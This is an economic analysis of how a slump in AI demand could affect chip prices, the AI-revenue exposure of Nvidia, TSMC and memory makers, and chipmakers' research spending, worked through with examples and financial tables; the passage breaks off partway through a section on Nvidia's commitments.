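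Cheap used accelerators would also put pressure on the price of new ones. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has roughly doubled in the past year, so much of the surplus would be recent hardware that could closely substitute for its new chips. Kress told investors that the risk in backing AI laboratories' purchases was limited because the equipment "can be redeployed to support other customers". That is reasonable if one laboratory fails while demand elsewhere is strong, but in a general slump the redeployed machines would take customers away from new ones.

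### A worked example

A hypothetical accelerator with proportions close to Nvidia's costs $10,000 to make, of which $6,300 is memory. The seller's gross margin is 75%, so the price is $40,000. The chip delivers 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, or 62.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

Suppose that a slump halves the price of memory and competition pushes the margin down to 60%. The chip's cost falls to $6,850, and its price falls to $6,850 ÷ 0.4, or about $17,100. The same chip then delivers 146 billion FLOP/s per dollar, 2.3 times as many as before. If performance per dollar normally grows 1.4-fold a year, that gain equals about two and a half years of progress (ln 2.34 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 2.5).

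The gain is smaller for someone building a whole data centre. If buildings, power and other equipment cost another $40,000 per chip and don't get cheaper, the total cost per chip falls from $80,000 to $57,100. Each dollar then buys 1.4 times as much computing, which is equal to one year of normal progress.

Like the other one-time gains, this one has a limit. A seller that gave up the remaining 60% margin would have nothing left for research, and memory makers can't sell below their running costs for long.

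Falling prices could temporarily hide a slowdown in the technology. Suppose the slump also slows underlying progress from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold a year, and the price falls take two years. The table gives FLOP/s per dollar of chip price relative to the start. The last column keeps memory prices and margins at their old levels.

| Year | No slump | Slump, as measured | Slump, at the old margin and memory price |
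|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 4.3 |

For the first two years, measured price-performance grows by more than 80% a year, and someone watching only that figure would conclude that progress had sped up. Buyers remain better off than without the slump for about five and a half years. This period could be longer in practice, because the example applies research cuts immediately, while real cuts take several years to affect new products. But if demand recovered in year six and restored the old margins and memory prices, buyers would get less than half the price-performance they would have had without the slump.

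Analysts could detect the slowdown earlier by tracking quantities that don't depend on price, such as transistor density, speed per watt and memory bandwidth per chip. In the current boom, rising margins and memory prices hold down measured performance per dollar, so the technology may be improving faster than that measure shows.

### Whether sellers would cut output instead

The example assumes that Nvidia lowers its margin. A seller with market power might instead make fewer chips and keep the price where it is, and textbook economics gives this objection some force. A monopolist earns the most when

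(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = 1 ÷ ε

where ε, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The size of the market doesn't appear in the formula. If half the customers disappear and the rest are as sensitive to price as before, the monopolist should halve output and leave the price alone. A 75% margin corresponds to an elasticity of 1.33.

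Elasticity would probably rise in a slump, however, because customers could buy cheap used accelerators instead and would have more time to switch to Google's or AMD's chips. An elasticity of 1.67 would be enough to lower the most profitable margin to 60%. Nvidia also can't control the output of machines it has already sold, so rents would fall whatever it did.

Nvidia's purchase commitments would make it harder for the company to cut output in a slump. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that they rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The new total equals more than three years of product costs at the latest quarter's rate. Once Nvidia has to pay for components, building chips with them and selling the chips cheaply can be better than leaving the components in a warehouse. Nvidia could also renegotiate with suppliers or write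 the components off. It took a $4.5 billion charge when US export rules cut off sales of the H20, a chip made for China, according to its August accounts (Nvidia, 2026). The charge lowered its reported margin without making any chip cheaper, so a falling margin doesn't always mean falling prices.

A mild slump might not affect Nvidia's prices at all. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. If demand fell well short of those forecasts, the only effect might therefore be a shorter wait for chips. Nvidia might also prefer to offer easier credit, as it already does for some AI laboratories and cloud companies, rather than cut prices. Easier credit makes computing cheaper for the buyer but doesn't appear in data on chip prices.

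Memory makers have less control over their prices. Three large companies sell similar products, and their factories are expensive to build but comparatively cheap to run. In 2023, prices collapsed despite production cuts. But cheaper memory alone would help Nvidia's customers only slightly. In the worked example, if the seller keeps its $30,000 margin and passes on only the $3,150 saved on memory, price-performance improves by less than 9%, or about three months of normal progress. Google would gain proportionately more, because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on its own chips and memory is a larger share of their cost. For other buyers, a large fall in the price of new accelerators would depend mainly on Nvidia accepting a lower margin.

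## How much of the chip industry's income comes from AI

The argument that progress in AI chips depends on AI revenue assumes that AI customers pay for a large part of frontier chipmaking. How true this is depends on the company and the measure used. AI's share of revenue limits how much income a company could lose in an AI slump, and its share of wafers limits how much factory capacity could go idle. A new manufacturing node also needs customers who will order early, while many of the chips on each wafer are still defective. For the past decade, those customers have mostly been phone and PC makers.

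### Nvidia and TSMC

Nvidia gets almost all of its income from AI. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 93% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Of this, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Sales to the second group had nearly tripled in a year. Some of these customers rely heavily on borrowed money, so they would probably be the first affected if financing became harder to get.

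Some data-centre demand would survive an AI slump. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told investors in January that one of the large cloud companies credited AI with helping its social-media business. That business would presumably keep buying chips. But Nvidia depends heavily on data-centre sales. Its other businesses brought in $8.2 billion in one quarter, and it expects operating expenses of about $11 billion in the next.

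TSMC's exposure to AI is harder to work out because the company reports revenue by "platform", the type of product a chip goes into. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports that high-performance computing (HPC) made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%. HPC is a much wider category than AI. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC discusses PC and server processors, graphics chips, network processors and AI accelerators together. The processors in Apple's computers and tablets also count as HPC, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by SemiAnalysis.

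On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI accelerators alone provided a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, a year in which HPC as a whole provided 58%. Accelerators provided about 15% in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

This figure is too narrow for estimating the effect of an AI slump. According to TrendForce, it covers data-centre GPUs, other AI processors and the controller chips in HBM stacks, but not the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into the same racks and would lose their buyers at the same time. Wei said that networking chips called "non-AI" are in fact related to AI. TrendForce also cites a broader estimate, which includes AI features in phones and other devices and puts AI at over a third of TSMC's quarterly revenue in 2025. This estimate is too broad, since people would still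 buy phones during an AI slump.

Chips for AI data centres brought in roughly $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a little over 40% of TSMC's revenue, if the rest of its HPC business has stayed the same size since 2025. HPC as a whole brought in about $32 billion that quarter. In 2025, HPC other than accelerators made up about 40% of TSMC's $122 billion revenue, or $12 billion a quarter. The true AI share could be higher, because some of that $12 billion already came from networking for AI, or lower if sales of ordinary server processors have grown.

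Nearly all of TSMC's recent growth has come from high-performance computing (HPC). A year earlier, HPC provided 57% of revenue and smartphones 30%, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Total revenue rose by 41% in dollars over the year, so HPC revenue must have risen by about $13 billion a quarter, while smartphone revenue stayed just under $10 billion. A slump in AI demand would therefore threaten most of TSMC's growth but less than half of its revenue. If AI data centres bought nothing, TSMC would still take in $27 billion a quarter, which is more than in 2024, when its revenue for the whole year was about $90 billion.

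TSMC's exposure to AI will probably keep rising. In January the company forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, and total revenue by about 25% a year. Those rates would take accelerators alone from 15% of revenue in 2024 to about 45% in 2029. By October Wei thought the accelerator forecast might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026), though total revenue was also growing faster than planned. A slump in AI demand in 2029 would hurt TSMC considerably more than the same slump in 2027.

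### Memory makers and equipment suppliers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the memory makers' most obvious link to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought over 90% of it by value in 2025. But HBM is a modest part of what SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell. Micron put the HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, about 16% of the $220 billion that Gartner (2026) gives for all memory.

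HBM takes up a larger share of DRAM factories than its sales suggest. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free about 7% of the DRAM the world needs in 2026, equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand. Those figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of all DRAM by memory capacity, and consumer devices for about 28%. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it occupies between a fifth and a quarter of DRAM wafers. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's new Vera processor, which sits alongside the GPUs, comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor.

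Memory makers depend on AI more through higher prices than through sales to AI companies. Gartner forecasts that memory revenue will rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, mostly because of the AI-driven shortage. Phone makers now pay several times the old price for DRAM, and memory makers would lose that extra income in an AI slump. Counting only sales to AI customers therefore understates their exposure. If memory revenue fell back to its 2025 level, memory makers would lose almost three-quarters of their 2026 revenue.

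Equipment makers such as ASML are one step further from AI customers than chipmakers are, and most of their machines can make chips for anyone, so AI's share of their income depends on why chipmakers are buying. Suppose a foundry has 100 machines, 40 of which work on AI chips. Each year it replaces five worn-out machines and adds 20 to meet new AI orders. AI uses 40% of the foundry's machines but accounts for at least 80% of the year's equipment purchases. Real foundries also buy machines to start new nodes, which lowers that share, but because nearly all of TSMC's growth comes from HPC, AI's share of equipment orders is probably well above its share of TSMC's revenue.

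### Estimates for the whole industry

Gartner expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of world chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* puts AI chips at roughly half of revenue in 2026. The two estimates for 2026 are close in dollar terms, since Gartner's percentage works out at about $568 billion and Deloitte's estimate is about $500 billion.

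Deloitte and Gartner disagree about everything else. Deloitte, writing early in the year, used a forecast of $975 billion for the whole market, while Gartner's August forecast is $1,555 billion. Memory explains the entire gap, since Deloitte expected about $200 billion of memory revenue and Gartner expects $837 billion. Deloitte's AI figure is also fairly crude. The firm started from $300 billion, and when the industry's statistics body added $175 billion to its forecast for the total market, Deloitte attributed the whole increase to AI and raised its estimate.

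Gartner's estimate is the better one for 2026 because it includes the jump in memory prices. But it probably understates the industry's dependence on AI, since the extra money that phone and PC makers pay for scarce memory presumably counts as non-AI revenue.

### Wafers and packaging

AI customers buy expensive chips, so they can supply a large share of a foundry's revenue while using a small share of its wafers. Epoch AI estimated that the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of wafers at the 3-to-5-nanometre nodes. It calculated the number of accelerators from sales, converted that number into wafers using die sizes and yields, and compared the result with total supply, which it inferred from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices.

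Epoch AI estimates the supply of those wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million, so the four designers' 12% is about 400,000. That is less than 3% of the 15 million wafers TSMC shipped in total in 2025, yet accelerators brought in nearly a fifth of its revenue that year. Advanced wafers cost far more than old ones, and accelerator customers also pay for packaging. Kundojjala and colleagues give both $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion for TSMC's 2025 revenue from CoWoS packaging.

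Chiam and colleagues forecast much higher shares for a single node, TSMC's N3, with AI taking just under 60% of its output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 and 2027, forecast in March 2026 |
| Wafers | All 3-to-5-nanometre production | TSMC's N3 only |
| Chips | Accelerators from four designers | All AI accelerators, plus host processors and networking chips |
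| AI share | About 12% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

AI's share of the income from a given manufacturing node depends heavily on the year, because AI chip designers are all changing nodes at once. In 2025, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 still used versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, while the 3-nanometre generation, N3, was used mainly for phone and PC chips. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's newer TPUs are all on N3, along with the processors and switches that connect them.

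The two estimates can be roughly compared by working out AI's share of all advanced wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. AI uses about 60% of N3 output, and phones share the rest with PC and server processors, so N3 output must be at least 1.05 million wafers, with more than 600,000 going to AI. AI's N3 wafers alone equal nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's total for all advanced wafers in 2025. Blackwell, which uses the older node, is still outselling Rubin in 2026. If Blackwell and other AI chips on that node need another 400,000 wafers, AI's share of all advanced wafers is about 30%.

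A share of 30% fits the revenue figures reasonably well. N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, so AI's part of N3 is about a fifth of all wafer revenue. Blackwell adds to that, and TSMC expected packaging to bring in a low-teens percentage of company revenue in 2026. Together these could plausibly reach the roughly 40% found by subtraction.

The 86% for 2027 is less informative than it looks because it partly reflects phone makers' planned move to N2. As they leave the older node, AI's share of it rises even if AI orders stay the same.

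### Whether factories would go idle

By Deloitte's figures, AI chips bring in about half of the industry's revenue but make up fewer than 20 million of the more than one trillion chips sold each year. Because the volume is so small, Deloitte concludes that a fall in AI demand "likely wouldn't mean that fabs go idle" and would have relatively little effect on toolmakers, though it would reduce the revenue and share prices of companies that benefit from AI. Deloitte makes exceptions for some packaging, memory, power and communications chips.

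The number of chips is a poor measure of how busy factories are, because the average chip, which sells for 74 cents, is tiny, while AI accelerator dies are among the largest made. (Deloitte puts the AI share of units at about 0.2%, but its own figures work out to 0.002%.) Silicon wafer shipments are better evidence for Deloitte's point. They rose only about 5% in 2025, while chip revenue rose 22%.

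Whether Deloitte's claim holds for advanced factories depends on the year. If AI orders fell by 40%, factories would lose about 5% of their work at AI's 2025 share of advanced wafers, which was 12%, and Deloitte would be right. With AI at 60% of N3, they would lose 24% of that node's work, and at 86% they would lose 34%. Deloitte considers orders for 2026 safe and sees the danger in 2027 and 2028, when N3 will depend most on AI.

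Three things would limit the damage. TSMC can't meet all the demand for N3, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short for two years, so a small drop in orders would only reduce the unmet demand. Phone and PC makers that couldn't get N3 wafers could take some of the spare capacity, although phone makers would have to increase their N3 orders by more than half to fill a gap of 24%. TSMC can also move some equipment between nodes. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described converting 5-nanometre tools to N3 and sharing capacity among three generations. In a slump, this would spread the spare capacity across nodes, but TSMC would still need customers for it.

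TSMC's new N3 factories are stronger evidence against what Deloitte says about toolmakers. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on the October earnings call, TSMC normally stops adding capacity once a node reaches its target. It made an exception for N3, with new factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and then another in Taiwan. TSMC is unlikely to have needed all of these for phones and PCs, so part of what toolmakers earn from equipping them comes from AI.

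Deloitte was right to make an exception for packaging. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, almost entirely for AI. A 40% fall in AI orders would idle more than a third of it. Phone makers couldn't use most of that capacity, because Apple packages its phone processors with a different TSMC process, InFO, on different production lines.

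Memory makers would face a glut instead. They can make ordinary DRAM on wafers they had reserved for HBM, and each bit of HBM they give up makes room for about three bits of ordinary DRAM. If HBM output fell by 40% and the makers kept every wafer in use, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by about 12% while prices were already falling.

### Who buys a new node first

A new process starts with many defects, and large chips suffer most from them. In a simple model,

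yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

Suppose a new node has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The yield is then 82% for a phone processor of 1 square centimetre and 20% for an accelerator die of 8 square centimetres. Once engineers cut defects to 0.05 per square centimetre, the yields rise to 95% and 67%. Accelerator designers can salvage some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts, but small chips are still the natural first product for a new node.

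Apple has bought most of those small chips. In 2013 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, committed about $10 billion to 20-nanometre capacity because he expected Apple to fill it. Intel had already turned Apple down, judging that the volume wouldn't justify the low margin. Apple's yearly spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Apple never accounted for more than about a quarter of TSMC's revenue, but it took over half of the early output of each major node, and in some cases nearly all of it. TSMC also knew Apple's orders three years ahead, so it could plan its factories around them.

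Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that Apple "effectively funded the yield learning curve" and that TSMC could not have afforded its pace of research without the iPhone. The second claim is plausible but hard to test. "Funded" also overstates Apple's role in the first few years, when TSMC bore most of the risk and Apple's contribution was the prospect of very large orders. TSMC borrowed to build the 20-nanometre factories, and Apple then gave Samsung more than 60% of its orders for the following generation.

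AI chip designers have mostly stayed one node behind phone makers, whose chips went through the worst of the yield problems first, but this is changing. Kundojjala and colleagues put Apple's share of the N2 generation at 48%, which would make N2 the first new node in a decade that Apple doesn't dominate. They count A16, a variant that delivers power through the back of the chip, as part of that generation. A16 suits large processors, and they expect phones to skip it. AMD is using N2 for part of its MI400 accelerator.

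For A14, the node due in 2028, the same analysts expect Apple's share to recover to 67%, because TSMC is designing A14 for phones as well as large processors. If they are right, an AI slump in the late 2020s would leave TSMC with most of its early customers for the next node. But their forecast dates from January 2026, and AI demand has grown considerably since then. In July Wei reported strong interest in A14 from both phone and AI customers, and by October more customers were working on A14 than had been working on N2 at the same stage. Apple's share may well be lower than 67%. Even if it only matched the 48% it has of N2, Apple, which has no great stake in data centres, would be buying about half of the newest node.

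### Whether phones and PCs could pay again

In 2026, phones and PCs look like weak substitutes for AI as a source of chip income. In March, Chiam and colleagues described the phone and PC markets as saturated and expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10% to 15% over the year as expensive memory pushed up prices. In October, TSMC was still warning that costly components were hurting consumer products, and said it was planning cautiously for 2027.

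TSMC's phone business has held up much better than phone sales in general. Its income from phone chips was about the same in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Wei's explanation in January was that TSMC mostly supplies expensive phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices. These phones also use the newest nodes, so a slump in cheap phones does little damage to the customers who matter most for new technology.

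Cheaper memory would save device makers a lot of money. Gartner's growth rates imply DRAM revenue of about $560 billion in 2026. If consumer devices use 28% of DRAM and their makers pay the average price, those makers spend nearly $160 billion on it. Halving the price of DRAM would save them almost $80 billion a year, about twice what TSMC earns from all its phone chips. This is a loose estimate, since different buyers pay very different prices for DRAM.

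Little of that saving would reach TSMC. Device makers could lower their prices, keep the money as profit or put more memory in each device. The direct benefit to TSMC would come from higher device sales. If phone shipments recovered by 15% and TSMC's phone income rose in proportion, it would gain about $6 billion a year, while a 40% fall in its income from AI data centres would cost it about $31 billion. PCs would add something, but phones and PCs together couldn't come close to replacing the lost revenue or filling all the factories TSMC is building.

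Sales of phone and PC chips might still fund new nodes without AI revenue. TSMC earns nearly $40 billion a year from phone chips, several times the roughly $8 billion it spent on research in 2025, and phone and PC customers were the main buyers of N3 when it was new. But each node costs more than the one before. TSMC says that N2 capacity needs substantially more capital spending than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 will need more still. With phone income flat, TSMC would probably have to build fewer factories for each node, charge more per wafer or wait longer between nodes.

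Phones and PCs could also support only part of the technology that accelerators need. Apple wants denser and more efficient transistors, and density has been the largest source of steady improvement in price-performance. But the consumer market has little use for HBM or TSMC's CoWoS packaging. If AI customers stopped paying for those, SK Hynix, its rivals and TSMC would have no other large group of buyers for them.

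## Whether chipmakers cut research and factory spending when revenue falls

A chipmaker that loses revenue can avoid cutting research straight away by building fewer factories, stopping share buybacks, borrowing, or spending its savings. In past downturns, chipmakers usually cut factory spending fast and research much less. Nvidia and TSMC now earn so much more than they spend on research that they could keep paying for it through a very deep slump, though they would also need money for commitments they made during the boom. Memory and equipment makers are probably more vulnerable to a slump.

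### Why firms protect research

Most of a research budget pays for people. The engineers who can get a particular transistor or memory stack working learned much of that skill on the job, and few others could replace them. A firm that dismisses a team for two years saves their pay, but may afterwards find its best people working for a rival.

Chip projects also take years, and they become harder to cancel as they near completion. If a firm has spent $8 billion of the $10 billion needed to develop a new node when sales collapse, cancelling saves only $2 billion and loses the node. A project that has used only $1 billion is much easier to stop, because cancelling it saves $9 billion. Firms would therefore tend to cut the technology furthest from sale, and buyers might not notice the effects for five years or more.

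A foundry that is late with a new node can also lose a whole generation of orders, because customers choose a process years before their chips go on sale. This risk remains in a slump, and falling behind might do even more harm when there are fewer customers to compete for.

Unlike research spending, capital spending mostly buys capacity for expected orders. A firm with idle machines gains little from buying more, and it can usually build the factory later. Factories also cost far more than research. In the first half of 2026, TSMC spent NT$847 billion on property, plant and equipment and NT$141 billion on research, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). To save NT$50 billion, it could cut capital spending by 6% or research by more than a third.

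American chipmakers have behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) describes their research spending as "consistently high, regardless of cycles in annual sales". Their capital spending fell from 2001 to 2003 and again, sharply, in 2009, though the association attributes the earlier fall partly to the completion of several large factories and a shift of manufacturing to foundries. The association also campaigns for public money for chip research, and worldwide research spending has been less steady than its description suggests.

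### Research over the business cycle

In US data, total research spending tends to fall in recessions, although one economic theory predicts that firms will do more research then. According to the theory, engineers who help fill orders during a boom have less to do in a slump, so a firm loses little output by moving them to research. In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), the economist Gadi Barlevy offered an explanation for the decline. Rivals soon copy or improve on an invention, so the inventor makes most of the profit from it early and wants those early years to coincide with a boom. Firms may therefore concentrate research in good times even when society would benefit from more of it in bad times.

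Barlevy's explanation seems to fit accelerator design better than manufacturing technology. Nvidia releases products yearly, so it has some room to choose when to launch them. A manufacturing node like N2 takes about six years to develop, and nobody can predict a boom that far ahead.

Access to credit also affects how firms' research spending responds to a slump. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors studied about 13,000 French firms over roughly a decade in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012). Among firms that could borrow easily, research made up a larger share of total investment in slumps. Among firms short of credit, research's share fell sharply in slumps and didn't rise by as much in recoveries. This second pattern appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security.

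The study measured research as a share of investment, so a firm that cut factory spending by 40% and research by 10% would count as shifting towards research. Few of the firms made chips. Still, the distinction is useful. At the end of September 2026, TSMC's cash exceeded its debt by NT$2,985 billion, or about $93 billion, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*. That would pay for ten years of research at its second-quarter rate. Young companies that design AI chips with venture capital have no such reserve, so a slump that began with a shortage of financing could end some of their projects while TSMC's continued.

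### Four falls in four decades

Worldwide research spending by chip companies has fallen in only four years since the 1980s, according to IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022). The table compares those declines with the change in chip sales in the same years. The sales figures come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics for 2001, 2002 and 2009 and from IC Insights for 2019.

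| Year | Change in chip sales | Change in research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | −10% |
| 2002 | +1% | −1% |
| 2009 | −9% | −10% |
| 2019 | −12% | −1% |

Over 2001 and 2002, sales fell by 31% and research spending by 11%. In 2019, research spending hardly changed in response to falling sales. The exception is 2009, when it fell by about as much as sales. Banks had cut back lending, so the French results offer one possible reason. Another is that sales fell much more steeply from late 2008 to early 2009 than the annual figures suggest. We can't separate these two explanations with data from a single year.

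If sales fell 30% in an AI slump, research spending would fall by about 10% if it followed sales as it did in 2001 and 2002, or by about 30% if it followed them as it did in 2009. The industry hasn't cut research spending by 30% in any year since at least the 1980s, but there have been only a few downturns in that time, and none followed a boom as large as this one.

Research intensity, or research spending as a share of revenue, usually rises in bad years. This can look as if firms are making a special effort, but it mostly reflects the fall in revenue. IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D To Nudge Higher Through 2024* (2020) put the industry's research intensity at 13.0% in 2018 and 14.6% in 2019, when memory revenue fell by a third. Research spending itself fell by 1% and total sales by 12%, which accounts for the whole increase:

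13.0% × (0.99 ÷ 0.88) = 14.6%

Research intensity, the share of sales spent on research, falls in booms because sales grow faster than research spending. In 2021 research spending rose by 13%, but intensity fell from 14.5% to 13.1%. A drop in intensity in 2026 would therefore not mean that firms had lost interest in research, nor would a jump in 2028 mean that research was safe from cuts.

TechInsights, the research firm that now publishes the annual report these figures come from, put 2023 spending at $98.8 billion, or 17.7% of sales. Sales were weak that year, so a high share is to be expected. Spending in 2012 was $53.8 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *TechInsights* (2024), which implies average growth of 5.7% a year through 2023. The 2023 total may not be comparable with the $71.4 billion that IC Insights gave for 2021, so the apparent growth of 38% in two years is probably too high.

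Industry totals can also hide large differences between companies. In 2020 Intel, then the largest spender, raised its research budget by only 1% after a small cut the year before, while TSMC raised its budget by 26% and Samsung by 23%. TSMC's budget was a better guide to transistor density than the total, although Intel spent several times as much as TSMC. The totals also leave out equipment makers such as ASML, so they cannot be used to tell whether those firms protected their research.

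### Current budgets and plans

Nvidia spends mainly on research and TSMC mainly on factories. The table gives their latest half-year figures, along with figures for broader groups that include the memory and equipment makers.

| Company or group | Period | Research | Share of sales | Capital spending | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | February–July 2026 | $13.4 billion | 7.5% | $4.4 billion | 2.5% |
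| TSMC | January–June 2026 | $4.5 billion | 5.9% | $26.8 billion | 35% |
| US chip companies, including Micron | 2024 | $70.0 billion | 22% | $49.5 billion | 16% |
| South Korean chip companies, mainly Samsung and SK Hynix | 2023 | $8.0 billion | 10.2% | – | – |
| US equipment makers | 2024 scoreboard | – | 11.4% | – | – |

The Nvidia row comes from NVIDIA's August accounts, and the TSMC row comes from its half-year statements, with research spending converted to dollars. The American figures are from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the Korean ones are from DIGITIMES. The rows cover different years, and the Korean figure is higher as a share of sales because it comes from a bad year for memory.

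Nvidia and TSMC have both increased their research spending quickly, but their revenue has grown faster. Nvidia spent 64% more on research in the quarter to July 2026 than a year earlier, but research fell from 9.2% to 7.3% of its revenue. TSMC's research spending grew by 21% in 2025, according to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*, and by another 20% in the first half of 2026.

In October TSMC confirmed that its capital spending for 2026 would be $60–64 billion, of which it had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. It is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five, and expects to spend considerably more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. It gave no annual figures beyond 2026. 张 reports that analysts' average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, but TSMC can still decide to spend a different amount.

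TSMC plans to begin trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Because A14 would already be well under way, a slump in 2027 would be unlikely to stop it, though TSMC might build less capacity for it. Work on later nodes would be more vulnerable.

TSMC also plans to adopt High-NA lithography from 2030. High-NA machines are ASML's newest EUV systems, which collect light over a wider angle and can print finer lines. When an analyst asked whether TSMC was falling behind competitors that would adopt them sooner, Wei replied that by 2030 the technology would be close to mature and cheap enough for volume production. TSMC had more cash than ever when it made this choice, so lack of money doesn't explain the wait. But a slump could lengthen it, because TSMC would have to spread each machine's cost over fewer wafers.

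박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reports that TSMC reviews cloud companies' finances, construction and power supply to check that they can use what it is building. It has also sent its own staff to inspect data centres in the United States. TSMC found no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to become even tighter in 2027. These checks are better than simply trusting customers' forecasts, but they can't rule out finance becoming harder to get after TSMC has committed to a factory.

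### How far TSMC's revenue could fall

TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026 give an idea of how large a fall in revenue it could absorb. For every $100 of revenue, it spent $33.60 on production and $7.80 on operating expenses, leaving about $58.60 of operating profit. Judging by the previous quarter, about three-quarters of the operating expenses were research.

Suppose first that production costs shrink in proportion to revenue, while research and other operating expenses stay the same. TSMC keeps $66.40 of each $100 of sales after production costs. To cover $7.80 of operating expenses, it needs revenue of

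7.80 ÷ 0.664 = $11.70

Revenue could therefore fall by 88% before operating profit reached zero. If production costs didn't shrink at all, TSMC would need $33.60 + $7.80 = $41.40 to break even, so profit would reach zero after a fall of about 59%.

The true figure would lie between the two. TSMC would buy fewer chemicals and less electricity if it made fewer chips, but it would still have to record depreciation on its machines. The boom suggests that costs are mostly fixed in the short run. TSMC's revenue was 36% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its production costs rose by only 8% and its depreciation hardly changed. Higher prices account for some of that gap, but if TSMC lost revenue because it had to lower its prices, its production costs wouldn't fall at all.

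Profit leaves out most of the money that TSMC is spending on factories, because accounts spread the cost of a machine over several years. TSMC's operations brought in about NT$920 billion in cash in the quarter, and capital spending used NT$443 billion. The remaining NT$477 billion, its free cash flow, equalled 32% of revenue. The cash tests below assume depreciation of NT$180 billion a quarter, the average for the first half. They exclude lower taxes, which would help TSMC, and dividends, which would use cash.

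| What reaches zero | Fall in revenue if production costs shrink too | Fall in revenue if production costs are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 88% | 59% |
| Free cash flow, with capital spending unchanged | 41% | 32% |
| Free cash flow, with capital spending halved | 60% | 47% |

The cash figures are much lower if capital spending stays unchanged, but TSMC still wouldn't have to cut research after a 32% fall in revenue. It could instead halve capital spending, which would save more than NT$220 billion a quarter, about three times its entire research budget. It could also draw on its reserves. If revenue halved, costs stayed fixed and TSMC cut neither research nor capital spending, it would need about NT$270 billion a quarter from those reserves. Its net cash would last nearly three years, or less than two if it also kept paying dividends at the third-quarter rate.

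AI data centres account for a little over 40% of TSMC's revenue. A 40% fall in their orders would reduce revenue by about 17%, which TSMC could absorb without cutting any spending. Even if it lost all its AI data-centre revenue and its production costs did not fall, it would still make an operating profit. It would probably slow its factory building long before it could no longer afford research.

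These results will get worse as new factories open. TSMC's capital spending in the third quarter was about 2.5 times the depreciation assumed here. If depreciation rose to match it while revenue stayed the same, quarterly production costs would rise by roughly NT$260 billion. If costs were fixed, a 41% fall in revenue would then wipe out operating profit, compared with a 59% fall now. TSMC expects its new factories to bring in more revenue, so this would happen only if demand stopped growing just as they opened. A slump in 2028 or 2029 could therefore be much harder for TSMC than one in 2027.

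### Nvidia's commitments

Nvidia passes the same profit test by a similar margin. It reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter to October, and research usually makes up more than four-fifths of them. At its gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia could cover those expenses with $12.3 billion of revenue, 89% less than it had, if product costs fell in proportion to sales.

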